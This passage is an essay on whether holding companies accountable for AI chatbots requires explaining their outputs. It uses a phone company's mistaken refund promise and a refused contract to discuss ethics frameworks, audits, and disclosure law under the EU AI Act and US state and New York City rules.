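
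## Whether accountability requires explanation

If the phone company has to answer to a regulator or a court for what its chatbot wrote about the fee, either may ask, as a customer might, why the chatbot wrote it. Many ethical frameworks for AI are based on the assumption that nobody can hold a company to account for a system that nobody can explain. Several philosophers and lawyers disagree, and the dispute is largely about what accountability involves.

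### What accountability consists of

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces the idea to 1085, when William I ordered the property holders of England to declare what they owned. Today, authorities answer to citizens instead. Bovens complains that the term has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

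The forum need not be the actor's boss. It can be a person, such as a manager or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens counts fines, forced resignations and bad publicity as consequences, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can still get people compensation. Bovens was writing about European governance, but his definition fits companies too.

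Suppose the customer complains to a telecoms ombudsman about the lost fee. The ombudsman asks the company what happened, and the company sends its account. The ombudsman then asks how the company tested the chatbot, decides that the tests were inadequate and recommends a refund. This process meets every element of Bovens's definition even though nobody has examined the language model.

Suppose instead that the company publishes its system prompt and test results on its website, and no one has the job of questioning them. The company has been transparent, but Bovens does not count this as accountability because transparency need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The chatbot also cannot take the company's place as the actor, because although it can apologise and offer reasons when the customer complains, it has nothing to lose if the customer finds them inadequate.

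In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a positive quality of an organisation or official. A company that advertises "accountable AI" may be claiming the virtue without submitting to the mechanism.

### How ethical frameworks connect accountability to explanation

*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compares 47 principles from six prominent sets of principles for AI. It finds that most fit under four headings from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. It adds a fifth, "explicability", which combines intelligibility (how the system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). It joins the two on the grounds that justice requires knowing whom to hold accountable after a serious bad outcome, and that this requires an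 adequate understanding of why the outcome arose.

This seems too strong. The phone company may never find out why the model wrote "refundable", but everyone knows which company put the chatbot on its website. Understanding the cause matters more when several organisations are involved. If the mistake came from an old help page, the phone company is at fault. If it came from a defect that the model's developer knew about and concealed, the phone company would have a good case that the developer should share the blame.

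An expert group appointed by the European Commission made explicability one of the four principles in its 2019 ethics guidelines, reasoning that people cannot properly contest a decision without information about it. But the group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For those cases, it suggested other measures, including traceability, audits and honest communication about what the system can do.

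The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, separates accountability from explanation more clearly in its non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, organisations should give plain information about the factors or logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful". They should also provide information that lets people challenge an output that harms them, and the principle does not repeat the qualification there. Accountability has its own principle, 1.5, which relies on traceability. Organisations should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that they can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. An organisation could do much of this for a system whose inner workings it does not understand.

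UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI is more demanding. It calls for a meaningful explanation of any decision that affects a person, unless the effects are temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. It also treats transparency as necessary for liability rules to work. But the level of explainability it calls for depends on the context, so it would not require the phone company to explain every sentence its chatbot writes.

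### The argument in premises

The frameworks mostly assert the connection between accountability and explanation. Put as an argument, it would go roughly like this:

1. A company is accountable for its chatbot's answer only if it can justify the answer.
2. It can justify the answer only if it knows why the chatbot gave it.
3. It can know why only if the chatbot is explainable.

It follows that a company can be accountable only for an explainable chatbot. People who accept this usually infer that companies should not use opaque chatbots for anything important. But a company that already uses one could instead conclude, to its advantage, that nobody can hold it accountable for what the chatbot writes. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable has a reason to examine the premises closely.

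### Whether the company has to justify the answer

Bovens's definition requires actors to justify their own conduct. The phone company's conduct includes choosing the model, writing its instructions, testing it, letting it discuss money and handling complaints. People made all of these choices, and they can give their reasons in ordinary language. The company does not have to defend the sentence about the fee, which was false.

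The definition also requires only that the actor *has to* explain, not that the actor succeeds. If the company tells the ombudsman that it has no idea why the chatbot made the promise, it has given a poor account, and the ombudsman can judge the company accordingly. If accountability required a successful explanation, a company could escape it by learning as little as possible about its own products.

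A forum still needs enough facts to judge fairly. If the company says that it tested the chatbot thoroughly and that the error was highly unusual, the ombudsman needs the test results and a log of the conversation to assess those claims. Accountability therefore depends more on records of what people and programs did than on an account of the model's internal reasoning.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself, but if she suddenly starts dancing, he doesn't mind if she has no idea why. He thinks it would be silly to require children in general to be "explicable". Similarly, a bank may use an opaque program to flag suspicious card payments, because the customer can confirm whether a payment was genuine. But refusing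 someone a loan can harm them, so they are owed reasons whether a person or a program made the decision.

This is a better starting point than asking whether chatbots as a class should be explainable, because the phone company's chatbot might suggest a ringtone, state a fee and pass on a refusal in the same conversation, and only some of these call for reasons. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, takes a less restrictive position, treating explicability as a prima facie duty, which holds unless something weightier overrides it. On that view, the duty applies even to the ringtone suggestion, though it would be easily outweighed there.

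Robbins also sees a problem with requiring explainable machine learning for serious decisions. Whoever checks that the program relied on acceptable considerations must already know which ones are acceptable. He argues that they could then write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. This goes too far, because the phone company may know that missed payments are a fair consideration and skin colour is not, yet have no idea whether a missed payment should take off 5 points or 15. It can learn the number from past customers' records and still end up with a one-line formula. Robbins's argument is more persuasive against models whose considerations nobody can list, and there it supports Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for serious decisions.

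### Whether tested reliability is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they could justify this because it did work. The philosopher Alex John London applies this reasoning to medical AI. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises his view that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments succeed, and that preferring an explainable program to a more accurate one can leave patients with undiagnosed diseases. If he is right, a user can justify relying on an output without knowing why the system produced it.

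In another version of the argument, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that people may believe a system's results if a reliable process produced them. To count as reliable, the process must agree with expert knowledge as well as score well on tests. A program that claimed to detect criminals from their faces would fail the first requirement even if it did well on a test, because experts have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality. Maya Krishnan argues that investigators can find hidden discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without an explanation of the model.

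If tests show that the phone company's chatbot gets 2% of questions about fees wrong and its human staff get 4% wrong, the company has a respectable reason to switch to the chatbot. But this does not justify the particular wrong answer that the customer is complaining about. Buijsman compares the reliability argument to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. But courts also allow appeals, in which a higher court checks whether the trial followed the proper procedure. The higher court could do little with only a verdict and a statistic about how often juries are right.

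London's argument also suits medicine better than fees. Doctors and researchers may not know why a drug relieves pain, but somebody at the phone company decided that the fee was non-refundable and knows why. There is no gap in knowledge for an opaque model to make up for, and a fixed sentence written by staff would be right whenever it appeared in the right place.

Buijsman instead objects that an accurate system does not guarantee good decisions, because people use it badly. In one experiment he describes, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. In another, people used a system that was 86% accurate to help them judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 53.9% of the time with its advice, compared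 with 55.5% without it, largely because they usually stuck to their first answer when the system disagreed.

These results show that a test score for the AI alone is not enough. They are weaker evidence that explanations are the remedy, because explanations mostly failed to make people reject wrong advice in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. It is therefore reasonable to test the whole arrangement, including the people in it.

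Buijsman's other argument, which concerns accountability directly, is that explanations usually help an organisation make the right changes when something goes wrong. If the phone company knows only that the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, it does not know what to fix. This is a real advantage, though the company can get part of it by changing a help page or an instruction and running the test again.

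### Whether people meet the same standard

If an employee had told the customer that the fee was refundable, the ombudsman would probably have accepted "I thought it worked like the deposit" as an explanation, and would not have asked how the employee's brain produced the mistake. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people who call for transparent AI often hold machines to a higher standard than humans. We explain human decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, without describing the underlying neurons, and they thought a comparable level of explanation should be enough for machines.

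In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) makes a similar point about science. A critic of AI-based research had objected that nobody can guarantee an opaque program classified its data using only relevant features. Peters replies that nobody can guarantee this of human scientists either, because irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously, yet it can be rational to trust their classifications.

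The comparison is fair as far as human self-knowledge goes, since Lipton's admissions officers gave reasons that probably did not describe how they decided. But an employee's explanation is useful even if it is inaccurate in this way, because it commits them to a rule that colleagues can hold them to later. A chatbot that gives a reason in one conversation may not act on it in the next. A chatbot can also repeat one mistake about the fee to every customer, whereas an employee who misunderstands it misleads only the customers they speak to.

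Holding people and programs to the same standard also places demands on companies. If a phone company would have to give reasons when a clerk refuses a contract, it must also give them when a program does. And there is little reason not to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person where it can easily meet one. For example, a clerk cannot state exactly how much one missed payment counted against the customer, but the company can read the figure, say 15 points, from its scoring formula.

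### Checking a procedure without seeing it

The premise that only an explainable system can tell the company why it got an answer has a technical challenger. In 2017 Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that an organisation could prove it had followed a fixed procedure without disclosing the procedure. Their method relies on cryptography. For the phone company's scoring program it would work roughly as follows:

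1. Before taking any applications, the company publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters computed from the formula. The string does not reveal the formula, but the company cannot later substitute another formula that matches it.
2. With each refusal, the company issues a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a mathematical demonstration that the committed formula, applied to this customer's data, gives a score below 50. It reveals nothing else about the formula.
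3. The customer's software, or a regulator's, checks the proof against the commitment.

A company that secretly used a harsher formula for some customers could not produce valid proofs for them. Ordinary disclosure does not provide this valuable guarantee, since a company can publish one formula and run another. But the proofs show only that the company applied its formula consistently. If the formula subtracts 30 points for living on a particular street, every proof will still be valid, so a forum needs to see or test the formula to judge it.

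The method is less useful for the sentence about the fee. A company could in principle prove which model produced the sentence and from which text, although such proofs require a great deal of computation for a network with billions of weights. A proof would rule out tampering with the log, but it would not show why the model produced the word "refundable" or make the statement true.

Disclosure may achieve little even where a company allows it. In 2018 Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford described ten limits of transparency as a route to accountability. Seeing inside a system does not by itself give anyone the power to change it, and an organisation can hide important facts by releasing too much material. They recommended examining the whole arrangement of people and machines, not only the program. In the phone company's case, this would mean asking who decided that the chatbot could discuss refunds,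 and whether complaints about it reached them.

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, is more pessimistic about explanations that a second program produces after the fact. He compares them to a translation from a language that only the translator can read. If we could check the translation, we would not need it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, report a similar criticism, that such explanations merely rationalise the output.

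Robbins's comparison leaves out experiments. Lindsey and colleagues could not read Claude's network like a page of text, but they could alter its features and see whether the answer changed as their explanation predicted. Approximate explanations may also have some value. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that they can help clinicians justify decisions made with an AI system's advice. But clinicians can check an explanation against their medical knowledge, while a customer refused by a scoring program has nothing equivalent to check it against.

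Robbins is more convincing about generated text. He points out that people need to verify the claims in it. Anyone with the price list can establish that the chatbot was wrong about the fee, and explaining the network would not make this any clearer.

### Audits as an alternative

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that individual explanations leave the work to the person harmed, who has to ask for the explanation, understand it, spot what is wrong and pursue a complaint, usually without expert help. Few customers would do all this over an application fee. Edwards and Veale preferred to put more of the burden on organisations and regulators, through measures such as impact assessments, certification and audits.

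They also distinguished two kinds of explanation, which Robbins's 2019 paper describes. A *subject-centric* explanation concerns one person's case, such as the level of debt that led to a refusal. A *model-centric* explanation covers the whole system, including its training data, purpose and performance, and how its developers tested it for bias. Robbins does not count the model-centric kind as explicability, because it leaves out the considerations behind a particular decision. It is still close to what an auditor would want.

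An audit of the phone company's chatbot could be fairly simple. Testers write 1,000 questions about fees, phrased as customers phrase them, and compare each answer with the price list. If 20 answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 2%, and the true rate probably lies between about 1% and 3%. If 50,000 customers a year ask about fees, the company should expect to misinform around 1,000 of them. Neither a single customer's complaint nor a faithful explanation of one answer would have revealed this.

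Audits have their own weaknesses. A small audit proves little. If the testers had asked 300 questions and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. The results also go out of date when the developer updates the model or someone edits the system prompt. And a company that writes its own test questions may avoid the difficult ones.

The scoring program is harder to audit because the company never learns whether the people it refused would have paid their bills. It could find out by accepting a small random share of applicants who score below 50 and tracking whether they pay. An auditor could also change only the address in a set of applications and see which decisions change. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* goes further and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, since it may be impossible to extract the explanations people want from the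 systems that make them.

### What audits leave out

An audit can show that a program is right 98% of the time and fair on average, but a customer who has been refused wants to know why. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", which means looking after their own interests when an institution has power over them. This includes planning around the institution's rules beforehand and contesting its mistakes afterwards.

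The scoring formula illustrates her point. The customer scored 47 because the company's data showed one missed payment. Suppose the bank had recorded the missed payment by mistake. Without it, the score would be 62 and the company would have offered a contract. The customer is probably the only person who could notice the error, and only if the company discloses that a missed payment lowered the score. An audit would be unlikely to catch it, because the program worked as intended on the data it received.

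Robbins doubts that applicants can do much with such information, because only someone with relevant expertise can judge whether a given level of debt justifies a refusal. He therefore thinks the explanation should go mainly to the person using the program, though he accepts that applicants may need one for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake. His doubt has some force against the idea that applicants could assess the lending policy, but less against Vredenburgh's argument, because people don't need expertise to know whether they paid a bill.

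Even a complete account of a model's rule may not be enough to judge it. In 2018 Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguished two problems that people often confuse. A model can be *inscrutable*, meaning nobody can follow its rule, or *non-intuitive*, meaning people can follow the rule but cannot see why it makes sense. Explaining the model solves only the first problem. If the phone company deducts points from customers who apply late at night, everyone can understand the deduction, but whether it is justified depends on why the company included the time of day, what data it used, which alternatives it considered and whether applying late is a proxy for something else, such as shift work.

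Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted organisations to document how and why they built a model as they did. This supports the demand for explanation, but the explanation would come from the model's makers instead of the machine. Under Bovens's definition, the makers are also the people who are held to account. The documents would be as useful to an auditor as to a court.

### The responsibility gap

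Some philosophers worry that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what learning machines do, a problem Andreas Matthias described in 2004 as the "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can meet these conditions. When a machine learns its behaviour from data, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in every case. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and there would be no point in blaming the machine.

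The refund message seems to fit. Nobody at the phone company wrote or intended it, and the model's developer had never heard of the fee. But language models are widely known to sometimes state false things with confidence, so the company could foresee that a model answering questions about money would sometimes get a fee wrong. It did not need to predict that particular sentence. Similarly, someone who lets an aggressive dog off its lead is responsible for the bite, even if they could not have predicted whom it would bite.

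Explaining each answer would still not close the gap. Robbins suggests that explicability is meant to give people meaningful control over an algorithm, because someone who knows the reasons for an output can accept, challenge or overrule it. Nobody at the phone company reads the chatbot's messages before customers do, so nobody could use an explanation to stop one. The company exercises control earlier, when it decides which topics to allow, which sentences to fix in advance and when the chatbot must pass a customer to a member of staff.

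A narrower gap may remain. Suppose the developer trained the model carefully, the help pages and instructions were correct, the company tested the chatbot well and fixed the faults it found, and the model still wrote "refundable" by mistake once in 10,000 conversations. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. But accountability in Bovens's sense does not depend on blame. A minister may have to answer to parliament for the mistakes of officials they have never met, and the company may likewise have to explain what it did and put the mistake right. The law can also make a company pay compensation without finding anyone at fault.

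In practice, organisations blaming one another may cause more trouble than cases where no one is responsible. A phone company might blame its chatbot's developer, the developer might blame the system prompt, and whoever wrote the prompt might blame the help page. Records would settle some of these disputes. Explaining the model would matter most in disputes between the phone company and the developer that records can't settle, and the customer should not have to wait for the outcome.

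### The fee and the refused contract

An ombudsman holding the company to account for the message about the fee needs its refund policy, the conversation log, the test results and the name of whoever decided to let the chatbot write freely about charges. The company can supply all of these without explaining the model. If all the text the model received was correct, the company may have to admit that it cannot explain the error. The ombudsman can then question the company's conduct by asking why it let a system with unexplained errors make promises about money.

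The customer also discovers this mistake without help, because the company won't return the fee. A wrong refusal is much harder to notice. Robbins asks how someone wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm would even know there was anything to demand an explanation for. If the company gave no reasons, the customer with the misrecorded payment would probably assume it was right and try another company.

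In the case of the refused contract, the premise that justification requires knowing why is close to true. The company has adopted a rule for deciding whom to turn away, and it has to justify applying that rule. Showing that the program is accurate on average is not enough, because the customer may be one of the exceptions. The company has to disclose which considerations counted and be ready to defend them. This is easy with the one-line formula. With the neural network that flagged addresses, the company would have to find out how much the address mattered and then defend treating people differently because of where they live, which might be much harder.

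None of this requires the chatbot to be explainable. The chatbot only passes on the result, so the company needs to make sure it reports the score and the reasons correctly, which can be tested. Buijsman reaches a similar view by a different argument. For him, it matters that people can explain the final decision, and an opaque system may support them as long as it does not largely replace them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate in medicine, likewise finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks explainability.

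The answer would change if the phone company dropped the scoring program and let the language model decide who gets a contract. The company would still be accountable, since the ombudsman could question it and it could face consequences. But it would owe every refused customer reasons, and the only ones it could readily offer would be those the chatbot wrote about itself. A company in that position should not use the model for this decision.

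## What the law requires chatbots and their makers to disclose

Legislators who demand "transparency" from chatbots usually mean that people must know they are talking to a machine. Most laws about chatbots do not require anyone to give reasons for an answer. The phone company could comply with a one-sentence notice at the top of the chat window, but the customer might still pay the fee.

Article 50(1) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the *provider* of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated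 20 July, give the details. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow them.

### Who has to tell whom

The phone company's chatbot runs on another firm's model. If the company had the chatbot built and offers it under its own name, the company is the provider and has to make sure customers get the notice. If it uses a vendor's finished chatbot, marketed under the vendor's own brand, the vendor has that duty. The firm that made only the underlying model has no duty under Article 50, though the guidelines encourage such firms to help.

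The duty covers only AI systems that people deal with directly. The guidelines exclude out-of-office emails and simple rule-based replies, which don't count as AI, and tools that help an employee write to a customer. If a clerk checks the chatbot's draft about the fee and sends it, the customer is dealing with the clerk, and Article 50(1) doesn't require anyone to mention AI. But if a clerk could have stepped in and nobody properly reviewed and sent the reply, the company must still give the notice.

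The scoring program also falls outside the duty, because it exchanges data with the chatbot and not with the customer. The customer therefore learns from the notice that the messages come from a machine, but not that a second program decided on the contract. The customer might reasonably assume that the chatbot assessed the application itself.

### When the machine is obvious

A provider can omit the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they were dealing with AI. This standard comes from EU consumer law. Under the guidelines, the exception applies only where there is almost no doubt. Most people have heard of chatbots, but that isn't enough, because they may not recognise one when they meet it. The provider also has to consider everyone likely to use the system, including children and elderly people.

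The exception covers a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot whose replies people might mistake for a human's. The phone company's chatbot would therefore not qualify.

### What the notice has to contain

The guidelines suggest wording such as "You are interacting with an AI system". A line in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The guidelines also reject "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) as a notice on its own, because it names a technology without explaining what the system does, what that means for the user or that the replies are artificial.

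This is sensible, since many people would not know what to conclude from the name. But the guidelines' suggested wording would not correct the common belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database. A customer who reads it could still think the AI system had looked up the fee.

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. Under the guidelines, chatbots should also give periodic reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in complaints handling and financial advice. So if the customer comes back to complain about the fee, the chatbot should probably remind them during the conversation that it is a machine. It must also tell anyone who asks.

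AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or concluding contracts, must tell people that they are artificial and also on whose behalf they are acting. If the customer sent an agent to negotiate with the phone company's staff, it would have to identify itself as AI and name the customer. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet, so the guidelines call for agents to identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to meet a person. An agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it needs authorisation or relies on another agent's output. Disclosure helps with accountability by showing who sent the agent, but it doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did.

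### Whether a notice calibrates trust

According to the European Commission, the notice should help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust in the content and the interactions accordingly". It can do this only crudely, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and a customer who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones believes 90 of them. On average, the customer accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If the notice makes the customer sceptical enough to believe only 70, they accept 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so they avoid four mistakes but reject 16 more correct answers.

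The notice could still help if it led people to check the answers that matter most. A customer who knows that a machine wrote the message about the fee may look at the price list before paying. But the notice doesn't single out that answer as one to check, whereas a link to the price list would.

Other disclosures required by Article 50 give the customer even less information about the answer. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect where they came from. A customer wouldn't see the mark, which would be the same whether a statement about the fee was true or false. Under Article 50(3), a company that used AI to detect anger in callers' voices would have to tell them that the system was operating. It would not have to tell them the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency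 obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a phone company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, but a fine would not refund the customer's fee.

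A company can also comply with Article 50 and still break other laws. According to the guidelines, EU consumer law separately prohibits misleading claims about the main characteristics of a product or service. That law is much more relevant than Article 50 to a false promise of a refund.

### Information for businesses and authorities

The AI Act requires fuller information about systems it classes as high-risk, but most of this information goes to the businesses that use the systems. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, partly because this can determine their access to essential services such as telecommunications. A neural network that scored the phone company's applicants would probably be high-risk, but a short formula that staff wrote probably would not, because the Act does not count a program as AI if it only follows rules set by people.

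Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their outputs and use them appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its outputs. The words "where applicable" allow for systems with no such capacity.

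If the phone company bought its scoring network from a vendor, its staff could learn from these instructions what a refusal score of 0.8 means and how often such scores are wrong. Article 13 gives the customer no right to see the instructions. If the company developed the network for its own use, it would be both the provider that must supply the instructions and the deployer that receives them.

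Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. An investigator could use them to check which data the network received and what score it returned, but not why those data led to that score. The chatbot's answers about fees are not a high-risk use, so Article 12 doesn't require the company to keep the conversation in which the chatbot promised a refund, even though that conversation is one of the records an ombudsman would most want.

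Article 26 requires deployers of listed high-risk systems to inform people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The phone company would therefore have to tell the customer that it had used the scoring network, a fact that the notice under Article 50(1) leaves out. Article 86 and data protection law cover the reasons for the refusal.

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the one behind the chatbot. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model and, on request, give this documentation to national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses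 a systemic risk.

The phone company could use this documentation to decide whether to let the model answer questions about money. The customer could learn from the public summary, at most, what kinds of text the model was trained on. None of this would explain why the model wrote "refundable" in a particular conversation.

Some of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems but kept the original date for the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.

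| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released earlier | Authorities, companies building on the model and, for the training summary, the public |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | 2 August 2026 | Anyone who talks to the system |
| Marking AI-generated content (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Anyone with software that detects the marks |
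| Instructions and logs for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 | Deployers and authorities |
| The same for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 | Deployers and authorities |

The postponement could still matter after December 2027, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before then only if its design later changes significantly. A phone company that introduced its scoring network in 2026 and made no significant design changes could keep using it without meeting the rules. Article 50(1) has no such exception for older chatbots.

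### Companion chatbots in the United States

American states have concentrated on chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on such "companion" chatbots as of September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

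All twelve laws require providers to disclose that the user is talking to AI. Some states require a notice only at the start, while others require repeated or persistent notices. California requires disclosure when a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Washington also requires providers to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. Several other states require this only for minors.

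The laws also impose duties that don't require anyone to know why a model writes what it does. Providers must have procedures for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help, and some states require them to publish these procedures. Ten of the twelve laws add protections for minors, such as blocking sexually explicit content or discouraging emotional dependence.

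Most of these laws would not require any disclosure to the phone company's customer. According to Tobey and colleagues, all except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes. Hawaii's law may not apply either. Most of the laws cover only humanlike chatbots that sustain a relationship over several conversations, and Tobey and colleagues do not list Hawaii among the five states with broader definitions.

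California has since required more than disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 10 September 2026 that amend the state's companion chatbot law (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The more substantial one, Adam's Law, requires operators to assess and document the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits, which no other state requires. Operators must also publish a child safety policy and use default settings that only a parent can change (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) also highlights the limits these defaults place on how long a child can chat. The audits resemble what Edwards and Veale wanted in place of individual explanations.

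In Colorado, the attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026, which may affect how the state enforces its law from 2027.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress has not replaced the state laws with a national one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. Trump also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. That exception would protect much of the state law on companion chatbots, but probably not rules for customer service chatbots.

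The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbots nationwide to disclose that they are not human and would ban AI companions for minors. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Reaching a person in customer service

Some recent rules on customer service chatbots offer customers a human as well as a notice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), its analysis of a customer service bill, that AI chatbots had become increasingly common "and everybody hates them". Governor Newsom signed the final version of the bill on 28 September 2026.

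*AB 1609* (reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026) forbids businesses with annual revenue above $500 million to present a chatbot as human. They must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, they must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue under this law.

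A phone company might not have to do any of this, because the law exempts services that are subject to the state's telecommunications service rules and comply with them. The customer in the example could therefore have fewer rights under this law than someone with the same complaint about a large online shop.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. The mayor's office called it the first of its kind in the country, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026), although California had enacted its law three weeks earlier. The city's proposal is broader in some respects, since it would apply to any company doing business in the city and cover phone menus as well as chatbots. The EU's approach, by contrast, leaves out simple rule-based systems. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes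 rules for automated customer service* adds that failing to tell customers clearly at the start that no human is answering would be a deceptive practice under the city's proposal.

The proposal would have businesses quickly connect people to a human if a chatbot can't help (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*). This would not quite give customers a right to reach a person. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) explains in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that the city would presume a business was breaking the rule if its system offered no way to reach a person, but the business could try to prove otherwise. A single step, such as pressing 0, would have to put the customer in a queue and give an estimated wait. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback.

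Unlike the disclosure rules, the draft also covers whether answers are true. A business that promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably gave irrelevant or erroneous information would commit a deceptive practice. If the phone company's chatbot kept misinforming people about the fee, the city could act without finding out why, though one wrong answer to one customer might not be enough.

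Businesses would also have to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations solved a problem without an employee and how many involved a customer returning within 72 hours of an earlier attempt. The second count helps check the first, because a customer who returns that soon may not have had their problem solved. Brinsa reports that the city justified the rule by citing a 2023 survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. A disputed application fee would probably also be hard for a chatbot to resolve.

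Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 from the third violation, and businesses would have to compensate the customers they had harmed. The rule was still a proposal on 17 November (WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026), and the public can comment until December (Newsroom America, *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal*, 2026). Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer quoted in Davy's *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (2026), expects the two sets of rules to reduce the savings from automated customer service but not to end its use.

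A customer who asked for a person before paying the fee would probably get the right answer, because an employee can look it up. But a customer who believes the chatbot has little reason to ask. After the refusal, an employee could explain the score if the company had given them the formula. California's law requires large businesses to put customers through to a person, but doesn't require that person to know why the company refused the contract or be able to change the decision.

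## The right to an explanation in European law

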